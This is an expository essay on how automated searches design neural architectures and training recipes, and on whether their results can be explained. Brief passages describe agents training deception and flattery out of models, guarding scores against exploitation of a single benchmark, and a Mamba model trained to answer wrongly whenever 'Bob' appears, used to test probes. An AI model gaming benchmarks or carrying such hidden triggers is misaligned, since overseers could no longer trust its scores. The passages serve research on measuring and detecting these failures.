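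Networks that learn fast have an advantage in a search because the search compares candidates long before they are fully trained. AmoebaNet's search trained each candidate for only a few passes over the data, and candidates that share weights get even less training of their own. Shu and colleagues conclude that this advantage is why searches choose wide, shallow cells.

These cells have less of an advantage after full training. Shu and colleagues rewired cells at random, and for every search they tested except AmoebaNet, some of the rewired cells ended up more accurate than the original. They also rewired all five popular cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error for all five on CIFAR-100, but raised it for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

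The explanation is therefore as much about how the search evaluates cells as about the cells themselves. It implies that a search that trained its candidates for longer would pick narrower and deeper cells more often. Shu and colleagues didn't run such a search, so their evidence for this prediction is indirect.

### The parts that carry the accuracy

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, asked which parts of a good cell make it accurate. They studied the top 5% of a public collection of more than 50,000 trained networks, found by random sampling and more than ten search methods. They changed each operation's type or source and used a model fitted to the collection to predict the average change in accuracy. The predicted change was more than 0.1 percentage points for only a fraction of the operations.

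They then trained real networks to check these predictions. On average, they had to disable six of the least important of the 16 operations in a pair of cells before accuracy fell significantly. Disabling almost half of the operations, starting with the least important, did about as much harm as disabling the two most important. Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference, even though searching for it separately had raised the number of candidates from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸.

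The important operations formed a pattern that people had already used in a network called Xception, which combines residual links with separable convolutions. A residual link is a skip connection that carries a cell's input around an operation and adds it to the result. Residual links appeared in 98.5% of the top networks, compared with about half of random ones. A separable convolution filters each channel of the image separately and then mixes the channels.

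Wan and colleagues tested the pattern by drawing cells at random under two rules. Two skip connections had to run from the cell's inputs to the first intermediate node, and every other operation had to be a separable convolution. Two of these cells, built into full-sized networks, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine cells from published searches had errors between 2.27% and 2.92% with the same training recipe. On ImageNet, one of the random cells had an error of 23.9%, compared with 24.0% for the best published cell in the comparison.

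The researchers also edited the nine published cells to follow the rules. Six improved, and the other three got worse by at most 0.04 points.

Few machine-found designs have an explanation this well tested. Wan and colleagues found the pattern in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it correctly predicted which cells would do well in larger networks and on other photographs. The explanation doesn't cover why residual links and separable convolutions help, but people designed both. The random cells also varied in width and depth, so the shape that helps a cell win a search seems to matter much less for its final accuracy.

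### Why DARTS drifted towards skip connections

Good cells need skip connections in the right places, but DARTS sometimes fills a cell with almost nothing else, and the resulting network performs badly. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* links such failures to the final rounding step. DARTS lowers the loss of the mixture, but that loss can change sharply with α. When it does, raising one operation from 58% to 100% and deleting the others can produce a network with a much higher loss than the mixture had.

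In 2021 Ruochen Wang and colleagues argued that α is also a poor measure of how much an operation contributes. They replaced it with an ablation, removing each operation from the trained mixture and keeping the one whose removal lowered accuracy the most. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a cell chosen this way had an error of 2.33%, against 2.44% for the original DARTS cell. That difference is only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs.

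The drift probably comes partly from the same early judgment that favours wide cells. A skip connection has no weights to train, so it is useful from the first step, while a convolution has to learn before it helps. Wan and colleagues add that skip connections are the only operations that can strongly raise or lower accuracy depending on their exact position, which makes their value harder for a search to learn.

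### How much credit belongs to the search?

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019), random search did almost as well as specialized methods. Li and Talwalkar drew architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. This gave an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with published errors of 2.89% for ENAS and 2.76% for DARTS. When they added weight sharing, random search performed comparably to DARTS on CIFAR-10 and gave the best result from any architecture search on Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset.

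Random search used the same search space as DARTS, so much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the operations and decided how to stack the cells. But the comparison doesn't remove the preference for networks that learn quickly, because early stopping also discards those that start slowly.

According to Wan and colleagues, earlier work by Yang and colleagues found that training settings, altered images and even random variation can affect measured accuracy more than the architecture does. The published results for DARTS are consistent with this. Networks built from its cell had an error of 2.76% in the original paper, 2.67% in the study by Shu and colleagues and 2.44% in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. This spread of 0.32 points is larger than the 0.17-point gap between DARTS and the best published cell in Wan and colleagues' comparison, although the networks also differed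 slightly in size.

### Rules from whole populations

In 2020 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues developed a family of networks called RegNet by studying a whole search space rather than looking for the single best network in it. They sampled hundreds of networks from the space, trained each briefly and examined the distribution of their errors. If they could fix a design choice without making the distribution worse, they no longer had to search over it. They repeated this until a few simple rules remained.

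The main rule is that a block's width, u, should increase linearly with its position in the network, j, so that u = w₀ + a·j. With w₀ = 24 and a = 36, the first four blocks would have ideal widths of 24, 60, 96 and 132, which the method then rounds so that neighbouring blocks often share a width. A person can use the rule to sketch a good network of a new size without running a search. Brief training could have favoured networks that learn quickly here too, so Radosavovic and colleagues checked that the smaller search space kept its advantage with longer training, larger networks and other kinds of block.

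### When a language model designs the search space

Since so much depends on the search space, researchers have begun to let language models build it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a network, then marks up to 20 places where parts can be swapped, with up to eight options for each. An ordinary evolutionary search picks the combination. The system had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, but the language model's first design alone beat the best published result on ten. The search still helped a lot on some tasks, such as one set of images projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%.

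Jeong and colleagues partly avoid the preference for fast learners. They train candidates for 30% of the full schedule, then train the best eight in full before choosing a winner.

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), language models ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, and the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in results. Much of that comes from which of six existing image and video models each experiment built on. The top 100 experiments all used the same model, as did the best runs from random search. The evidence is limited because Li appears to be connected with the software that ran the experiments.

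### Gates and convolutions from ASI-ARCH

The most ambitious claims come from searches for linear attention designs. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory after each token. DeltaNet, a human design, uses its memory to predict a token's value from its key, then uses the error to correct the memory.

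*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which language models propose changes to DeltaNet, write the code and analyse the results. The system ran 1,773 experiments, and the researchers call 105 of its designs state of the art. In the paper's first version, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, they counted 106 and compared them with Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo.

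The current version describes much less surprising designs. The best ones rely mainly on gates and convolutions and rarely use exotic components. A language model classified only 6.6% of their ideas as original and traced the rest to human papers or earlier experiments in the same search.

Xu and colleagues found the pattern by counting the components mentioned in each design's written motivation. This count shows only that good designs tend to have gates. The evaluator may have favoured gates regardless of how much they help. A third of each score came from a language model that graded candidates for qualities such as elegance and novelty, on a scale where DeltaNet got 5 points and Gated DeltaNet, a version with a gate, got 10. In the final tests, however, Gated DeltaNet averaged 50.5% accuracy and DeltaNet averaged 51.0%.

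The search may also have favored designs that learn quickly early in training, because it judged the 105 designs in models with 340 million weights trained on a billion tokens, or about three tokens per weight. Xu and colleagues then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. These beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on tests used during the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones, so some of the gain seems to be specific to the tests used in the search.

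A transfer experiment comes closest to testing the pattern. ASI-ARCH summarized its best designs as rules about routing, gating and stability, and applied them to three other human designs. The selected versions improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The 2.05-point gain was for the design most similar to DeltaNet, and that design had also started about two points behind the other two. The experiment suggests that the rules can help elsewhere, but it changes several things at once, so it can't show whether the gates are responsible. Testing that would require removing the gates from a winning design and retraining it, as Real and colleagues did with the parts of their evolved learning algorithm.

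*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

### A different evaluator, a different winner

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of a language model different scientific backgrounds and let them propose designs over 80 rounds. Each proposal had to include a reason the change should help and a result that would count against it, which gives people a hypothesis to test.

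The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector memory to an existing matrix memory. What the matrix returns depends on the query, while the vector contributes the same information to every query. The two predict a token's value together, and the vector corrects its share of the error first. If the prediction is too low by 4 and the vector makes up 1, the matrix has only the remaining 3 to correct.

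The order matters, according to the team's own experiments. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. One agent used that result to argue for reversing the order. This result is better evidence than a count of components, though it comes from small models whose scores can vary by chance.

Yujian Liu and colleagues also changed the evaluator. The main search scored designs on text prediction, reasoning and retrieval, and a second search scored them only on text prediction. The two searches produced different winners. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

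| Search scored on | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Reasoning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 34.59 | 46.40 | 42.3% | 26.7% |
| All three | 33.84 | 52.33 | 43.3% | 29.8% |

The study of wide, shallow cells lacked an experiment like this one, which changes only the evaluator. But each search ran only once, so two runs with the same evaluator might also have produced different winners.

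Retrieval improved most during the main search, but that gain shrank in later tests. On the quick test used in the search, Context-First DeltaNet beat the design it started from by 21 points. On the full test the lead was 4 points, and in models with 1.3 billion weights it was 0.4. On reasoning, the two designs scored almost the same during the search, but Context-First DeltaNet led by 1.9 points in the larger models.

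## Do machine-found training recipes have reasons behind them?

Searches have also produced training recipes, including rules for altering the images a network trains on. Many details of the best-known machine-found recipe seem to have no particular reason behind them, because choosing them at random works about as well. Language-model agents now build recipes from many small edits. People can recognize most of these edits but have rarely measured what each one contributes.

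### A policy with 150 settings

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so mirroring teaches the network to ignore which way the cat faces. In *AutoAugment* (2018), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the alterations.

The researchers listed 16 operations, such as rotating an image, inverting its colours or blanking out a square. Each operation gets one of 11 probabilities and one of 10 strengths. Two operations in a fixed order make a sub-policy, and five sub-policies make a policy, so there are (16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰ possible policies, or about 2.9 × 10³². The search tried about 15,000 of them on CIFAR-10, scoring each by training a small network on 4,000 photographs. This took about 5,000 hours on a graphics chip, and a similar search for ImageNet took 15,000 hours. They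 then combined the five best policies into one, which has 50 operations with three settings each.

During training, each image goes through one sub-policy picked at random. One sub-policy for photographs of house numbers slants the image with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colours with probability 0.8, so 72% of its images get both changes and 2% get neither. Cubuk and colleagues gave sensible reasons for both operations. House numbers often look slanted in photographs, and changing a number's colours doesn't change which number it is.

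Other details have no effect. Each of the three published policies contains an operation with a probability of zero, and many entries give a strength for "equalize", which ignores it. The ImageNet policy lists five of its sub-policies twice, which doubles how often they apply, but this may only be because some of the five best policies shared sub-policies.

### Random choices do as well

Cubuk and colleagues tested the settings by replacing the probabilities and strengths with random ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.4% to 97.0%. When they also chose the operations at random, accuracy fell to 96.9%, no better than with only the standard flips, crops and blanked-out squares. The search therefore seemed to have found useful settings.

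A year later, some of the same researchers matched these results with a much simpler method. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, pick N operations at random for each image and apply them all at the same strength M, so an engineer has only two numbers to tune. Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed even those. They apply one random operation to each image at a random strength. Their comparison includes these accuracies:

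| Method | Settings to find | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alterations | 0 | 97.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| AutoAugment | 150 | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 2 | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

Some of TrivialAugment's lead comes from a wider range of augmentation strengths, with rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. With RandAugment's narrower range, it still reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.9% for AutoAugment in the same codebase.

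Random policies did badly in 2018, when researchers drew each policy once and kept it throughout training. TrivialAugment, which makes a new random choice for every image, did well in 2021. The 2018 test showed that the searched policy beats a fixed random one, but not that a search is necessary. Variety is a likely reason for the difference in results, though the two studies also used different code, and the fixed policies applied up to two operations per image while TrivialAugment applies one. Researchers could test whether variety is the reason by training with 25 random sub-policies, then 250, then 2,500. If it is, accuracy should rise towards TrivialAugment's.

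A searched policy can also mislead people about which operations help. AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy mostly changes colours and rarely slants images. But in the RandAugment study, Cubuk and colleagues tested single operations by adding them to random sets of operations. Rotation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 1.3 percentage points and slanting by 0.9, while most colour changes made almost no difference. This may be because the networks in this test trained without the usual flips and crops, which AutoAugment's networks had. Moving and slanting an image may matter less when the network already trains on random crops.

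The RandAugment study explains one weakness of the searched policy. The best strength for the alterations increased with network size and the amount of training data, so a search that uses a small network and 4,000 images will tend to choose alterations that are too weak for larger networks and datasets. The results on ImageNet fit this explanation. AutoAugment and RandAugment did equally well on a small network, but on a much larger one RandAugment reached 85.0% accuracy and AutoAugment 84.4%.

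Müller and Hutter found that TrivialAugment, which picks image augmentations at random, needs tuning before it works for object detection, where a network also has to locate the objects in an image.

### Affinity and diversity

None of this explains why altered images help. Gontijo Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, proposed an account based on two measurements. Affinity measures how closely altered images resemble the originals from a network's point of view. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) gives it as a ratio:

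affinity = accuracy on altered test images / accuracy on the original test images

The network in this formula has trained only on unaltered images. If it classifies 90% of the originals correctly and 72% of the rotated versions, rotation has an affinity of 0.8. Diversity is the training loss of a network trained on the altered images, so it is high when those images are hard to fit.

In their experiments, neither measurement alone predicted how much an alteration would help, but the two together did. Extreme cases show why both are needed. Leaving every image unchanged gives a perfect affinity of 1 but adds no diversity. Replacing every image with random noise makes the training data very hard to fit, but the network learns nothing about cats. *DivAug* (2021) found that the two measurements partly conflict, and suggested that the best alterations balance them.

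This account fits some of Müller and Hutter's results. On CIFAR-100, using only the maximum strength gave 83.0% accuracy, while mixing it with strength zero gave 83.5%, about as good as using all 31 strengths. The unaltered images may keep affinity high while the strongly altered ones add diversity. On house numbers, using only the maximum strength worked best. Müller and Hutter suggest this is because most operations change colours, and a digit usually remains readable after a drastic colour change. If so, affinity at maximum strength should be higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-100, and this is easy to check.

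The account is less useful for prediction, because people have to train a network on the altered images to measure their diversity, and by then they could just check the network's accuracy. The account also describes successful alterations but doesn't show that affinity and diversity make them succeed. A stricter test would compare very different alterations that have the same affinity and diversity. If the account is complete, they should help equally.

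### Twenty edits in two days

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent improve the training program of a small language model. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* describes the procedure, which he called autoresearch. The agent edits the program, trains a model for about five minutes and measures how well the model predicts new text. It keeps the edit if the result improves and otherwise undoes it.

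Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the larger model had 24 layers instead of 12, and that its time to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

In a separate run, whose log Garry's List reproduced, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. Most were adjustments that any specialist would recognize. For example, the agent raised the learning rate for some of the weights, extended the part of training during which the learning rate falls, and shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers could use.

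Some edits in the log come with short reasons, which vary in quality. The reason for the longer learning-rate decay is "more cooldown helps", which only restates the result. The reason for halving the number of tokens per step, from 524,000 to 262,000, is "more steps". This is a real explanation, because a model that processes half as much text per step can take about twice as many steps in five minutes. It also implies that the edit should help less in longer runs, which have plenty of steps anyway.

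The 11% gain is good evidence that the 20 edits as a group work on a larger model, but it doesn't show which edits caused it. Some may have passed the first test by luck. If 680 of the 700 edits were useless and 2% of those happened to improve the score slightly, the agent would have kept about 14 useless edits. Repeating each accepted experiment with new random starting weights would expose most of them.

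### Why removing one edit can mislead

An ablation that removes one edit at a time is reliable only if each edit has the same effect whatever the others are. The table shows two made-up cases in which that isn't true. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| Edits in the recipe | Either edit is enough | Both edits are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A only | 2.90 | 3.00 |
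| B only | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Both | 2.89 | 2.90 |

In the first case, A and B might be two ways to fix the same fault, such as a model that learns too slowly for a five-minute run. Removing either one raises the loss by only 0.01, so an engineer might decide that neither matters and delete both, which would raise the loss by 0.11. In the second case, removing either one raises the loss by 0.10, so the two edits seem to lower it by 0.20 in total, twice their real effect.

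Testing all four combinations shows that the edits don't act independently. If they did, the loss with both edits plus the loss with neither would equal the sum of the losses with each edit alone. The difference between these two sums is 0.09 in the first case and −0.10 in the second.

Reading the agent's log doesn't settle the matter either. In the first case, the log would show a gain of 0.10 for whichever edit came first and 0.01 for the other. gu-log calls Karpathy's improvements additive, but gains measured one after another always add up to the total, even if the edits overlap. In the second case, an agent that tries one edit at a time would reject A and then B, and never find that they work together. A recipe built this way is therefore more likely to contain overlapping edits than pairs that help only in combination.

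Twenty edits form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, far too many to test them all. The method from the RandAugment study needs fewer runs. It adds each edit to random sets of the others and averages the effect. Each edit's average would be 0.055 in the first case above and 0.05 in the second, and in both cases the averages add up to the real total. A few hundred five-minute runs might be enough for a rough estimate, and Karpathy's agent had already used 700. The averages would show which edits are worth explaining, but someone would still have to work out why those edits help.

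### Recipes for better behaviour

In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents more freedom and asked them to write down their reasons. The agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour out of small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

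For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap a method closed between the original score and a perfect one. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is low if any of them is low. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another scores 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 29%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for a method to win by exploiting a single benchmark.

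The winning methods also worked on tests that the agents had not optimized for. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never had access to. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the selected methods helped in almost every comparison. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize.

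The fixes' side effects are less certain. Anthropic, where some of the work took place, says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper claims only that they "largely" preserved them. The capability check rejected a method only if the whole margin of error around its score fell below the original model's, so a drop from 60% to 55% would pass if both scores had a margin of three points. The check covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The researchers later removed "reliably" from the study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

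Most of the methods were familiar. Among the 1,601 proposals, 98% of those aimed at reducing flattery trained the model on its own answers in which it did not flatter the user. Of those aimed at reducing power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly by direct preference optimization. For harmful requests, the agents combined ordinary safety training with a change to a direction in the model's internal numbers that controls refusal. These ideas all came from published research, so people can start from existing explanations of why they work.

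Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method and its motivation. A second model compared the paper with the code, and the agent couldn't change the paper after the result was known. This prevents an agent from making up a reason afterwards, but a good score doesn't show that the method works for the reason given.

When Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data in one run, they found that the objective mattered more. They also removed parts of the system that runs the agents, such as the forum where agents share results, but this helps explain how the agents find methods, not why the methods work.

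As each search went on, its methods became more complicated and scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Some of the later additions may therefore do nothing, like introns in an evolved program. Retraining with random subsets of a winning method's parts would show which parts contribute to its score. At 30 minutes per run, a hundred runs would take about two days on one chip.

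## What does an opaque design process add to opaque weights?

When a search chooses a training recipe, people may be unable to explain the trained network's weights, the recipe, or the search itself. An opaque search does little extra harm if people can rerun the recipe, examine its parts and check the result against an independent standard. It does more harm if the recipe is itself a neural network, or if training costs too much to repeat.

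### Weights, recipes and searches

Weights, recipes and searches can each be opaque while the others are clear. Some examples from earlier sections show this:

| Case | Weights | Recipe or program | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained with plain gradient descent | opaque | clear | none |
| Linear regression trained with a learned optimizer | clear | partly opaque | clear |
| AlphaDev's program for sorting three elements | none | clear | opaque |
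| Agent trained with Disco103 | opaque | opaque | clear |

In linear regression, each weight is the change in the output when one input rises by 1, no matter which optimizer found it. AlphaDev's program is just as easy to explain, although nobody can say why the neural network behind it selected one instruction over another. The searches that produced the learned optimizer and Disco103 count as clear because they followed gradients by a known procedure.

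Philosophers have usually located the opacity in the weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the trained network as opaque but training as transparent, because training follows known steps that beginners often have to program themselves. A neural learning rule makes part of the training opaque too. An agent trained with Disco103, from the DiscoRL project, gets its targets from another neural network. An engineer can program every step of the training and still not know why the rule set a particular target, so explaining how the agent learned would require explaining both networks.

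### What philosophers mean by opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the parts of it that affect what they can learn from it. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those parts. He was writing about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than any group of people could check.

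By this definition, something opaque can later be explained. In 1969, nobody could explain why Strassen's algorithm needs only seven products, but Grochow and Moore later found a reason. Nobody has shown that Disco103 is essentially opaque. Opacity also depends on the person. A company's engineers may understand a secret training recipe that is opaque to its customers. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it.

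Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy aside and considers the opacity that troubles even skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, which takes more than being able to read the lines.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the effects of the hardware and data.

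Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Herrmann and Pallez, for example, gained some functional transparency about the packing program c14 by watching its decisions, but little structural transparency. Thompson knew the complete wiring of his evolved circuit but lacked run transparency, because the output also depended on the physics of one particular chip.

Creel's example of functional opacity is genetic programming, where people may know the general type of algorithm that evolved but not the algorithm itself. She also notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. A search for training recipes adds another algorithm, the one that carries out the search.

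### When opacity does no harm

Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, in which people arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it holds. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that using an opaque network in discovery does no harm if the justification doesn't depend on the network.

One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic quantity, from its geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that the algebra and the geometry were related. By measuring which inputs mattered most, the mathematicians narrowed the geometry down to three quantities. They wrote a conjecture, found cases that violated it, revised it and proved the result:

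|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)/inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature of the knot K, the slope is calculated from the three quantities, vol and inj are two other geometric measures, and c is a constant. The proof doesn't refer to the network and would be just as valid if someone had guessed the formula.

Duede's other example, forecasting where aftershocks occur, involves no proof. The best theory scored 0.583 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. An opaque network scored 0.85, so researchers knew that the theory could be improved a lot. They compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all of the variation in the forecasts. Duede argues that the reworked theory is justified by its physics and its own predictions, so nobody has to know whether the network represents those quantities.

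Some machine-found designs can be evaluated separately from the process that produced them. Anyone can check the matrix multiplication scheme with 48 multiplications without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it. Herrmann and Pallez got their two-threshold packing rule from studying opaque programs, but tests of the rule itself support it.

### Recipes supported only by a score

Most machine-found training recipes are supported only by benchmark results, not by a proof or a theory. Duede accepts such results as a reason to pursue an idea, but says they typically fall short of what most disciplines require to justify a claim.

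How far short they fall depends on the claim. Suppose a network trained with a new recipe classifies 97% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, so this is precise evidence about how that network handles photographs of the same kind. But it is only one trial of the recipe, on one task and one type of network. An engineer who tested the network on another 10,000 photographs from the same source would learn almost nothing more about how well the recipe would work on a different problem. For example, TrivialAugment did well on several sets of photographs without tuning but needed tuning for object detection.

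A long record on varied tasks is much better evidence, and it can justify using a recipe that nobody can explain, as it does for AdamW. A recipe that a search has just produced has no such record, and there are four main arguments that its origin makes the problem worse.

### Can people forecast failures without a reason?

People who know why a design works can often predict where it will fail, as they can with AlphaDev's shortened sorting program. A search that only keeps high-scoring designs doesn't explain why they work, so on this argument people will discover a design's weaknesses only when it fails. c14 is a good example, because little in its code suggested how badly it would do on unfamiliar items.

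The usual reply is that human designs often lack a sound reason too. Batch normalization was introduced with a wrong explanation, and a wrong explanation can be worse than none if people trust predictions based on it. Recipes are also usually short, so people can look for the reason afterwards. Real and colleagues did this for an evolved learning algorithm, and Lizhang Chen and colleagues did it for the Lion optimizer.

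In both of those cases, though, the experiments took little compute. A company can't train its largest language model 20 times to see which parts of the recipe matter, so it has to test them on smaller models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, one change that helped smaller models made the training of larger ones collapse. The reply is also weak for neural rules such as Disco103, which is a neural network and has no separate lines to remove. For a short recipe on a small network, then, a missing reason mostly means that people have to spend time finding it, but it matters more when they can't repeat the training or divide the recipe into parts.

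### One recipe, many models

A fault in one network's weights affects that network and its copies, but a fault in a training recipe can affect every network trained with it. Comparing those networks with each other won't expose a fault they all share.

Creel describes a case from scientific software in which errors went unnoticed. Cosmologists relied on two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB. A team working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in both, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. Each package had returned plausible numbers, so people who used only one had little reason to look for a mistake.

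This argument applies to any popular recipe, whoever designed it. A fault in AdamW would spread further than one in almost any machine-found optimizer, because far more people use AdamW. Popular recipes also get more scrutiny, which is how Reddi and colleagues came to find the error in Adam's convergence proof.

Recipes found by machines could still be more likely to share faults if many teams search with the same few language models. The parallel agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, nearly all took the same basic approach to reducing flattery. Recipes that laboratories believe they found independently might therefore have the same fault. The cosmologists' solution would work here too. Engineers can train one copy of a network with a machine-found recipe and another with an unrelated older recipe, then compare how the two copies behave as well as how they score.

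### Scores that reward the wrong thing

No evaluator measures exactly what people want. A search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the highest scorer will therefore favour both good designs and designs that exploit the difference between the score and the goal. People who don't understand the winning design may not be able to tell which kind it is.

A winning recipe may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose 1,000 recipes are equally good, but their measured accuracy varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best will appear about 0.3 points better than average. Testing the winner again corrects this error, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the evaluator, which will favour the same design every time. Sygkounas and colleagues counted only each agent's best score, so their evaluator would have given an unstable rule full credit however often they repeated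 the test.

Creel gives an example of a flaw that people found by looking inside a network. Google researchers generated images to show the features a classifier used to identify dumbbells, and the images included forearms. The researchers suspected that the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Arms helped the classifier recognize dumbbells in those photographs, so a high score on similar photographs would not have revealed the problem.

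People also adjust their designs until a benchmark improves, and they seldom record every version they dropped. A search program can save each candidate with its score and its parent, a fuller record than most human projects leave. Humphreys described computations as opaque partly because they are too fast to follow. Creel replied that people can read the logs of a fast computation afterwards, but that a record can be too long and complex for anyone to check. A person can read the few edits that led to one winning program, but nobody will read every candidate from the search for Lion.

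Even a complete log doesn't show why a candidate scored well. Changing the evaluator to see whether the winner changes, as Yujian Liu and colleagues did, is often more informative. The danger comes mainly from selecting among many candidates, so a person who tried 1,000 recipes by hand would face it too. Machines increase the danger because they can try many more.

### Do old tools work on new architectures?

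If an architecture search moves away from the transformer, people might lose both the designer's reasons and their methods for studying trained weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers developed many of these methods specifically for transformers. It asks how recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV store information, and how to trace a cause through successive updates to their memory.

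People designed Mamba and RWKV, but both are a useful test for machine-found architectures because they replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, called the state, as DeltaNet and its machine-found descendants do. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three existing interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV.

The first tool, steering, adds a vector to a model's internal numbers to make some behaviour more or less likely. The vector is the average difference between those numbers on examples with and without the behaviour. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. The tuned lens predicts the next token from the numbers in a middle layer. These predictions improved from layer to layer in both recurrent models, as they do in transformers.

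For the remaining test, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted simple formulas, called probes, to its internal numbers, using only easy questions that mentioned "Alice". On hard questions with "Bob", one common type of probe scored 0.76 at identifying the right answer, where guessing scores 0.5. The same type of probe scored 0.69 on a transformer.

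The tuned lens needs only one feature of the transformer, that each layer normalizes its input and adds its result to a running total. Mamba and RWKV share this feature, so the lens works on them too. It should also work on a machine-found architecture that keeps the running total, however strange the rest of it is.

Researchers can also adapt a tool. Paulo and colleagues steered the recurrent models by adding a vector to their state. Adding it once, just before the answer, could make RWKV tell a story in French. Combining this with ordinary steering worked slightly better than either method alone. However, they didn't test methods that trace how the parts of a network work together.

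*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer called Pythia with Mamba, using sparse autoencoders to split each model's internal numbers into many features that ideally stand for one idea each. Wang and colleagues matched every Pythia feature to the Mamba feature with the most similar activity. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two copies of Pythia that started from different random weights. Single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. They also found that Mamba continues repeated patterns much as a transformer's induction heads do, with a short convolution passing information about each token to the next position.

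These matches may be less useful than they look. The highest correlations were mostly for simple features that respond to a single token. Two features can respond to the same words but affect the model's output differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that the activity of Mamba and a transformer had a similarity of 0.78, but that their functional similarity was only 0.23 and 5% of features were transferable.

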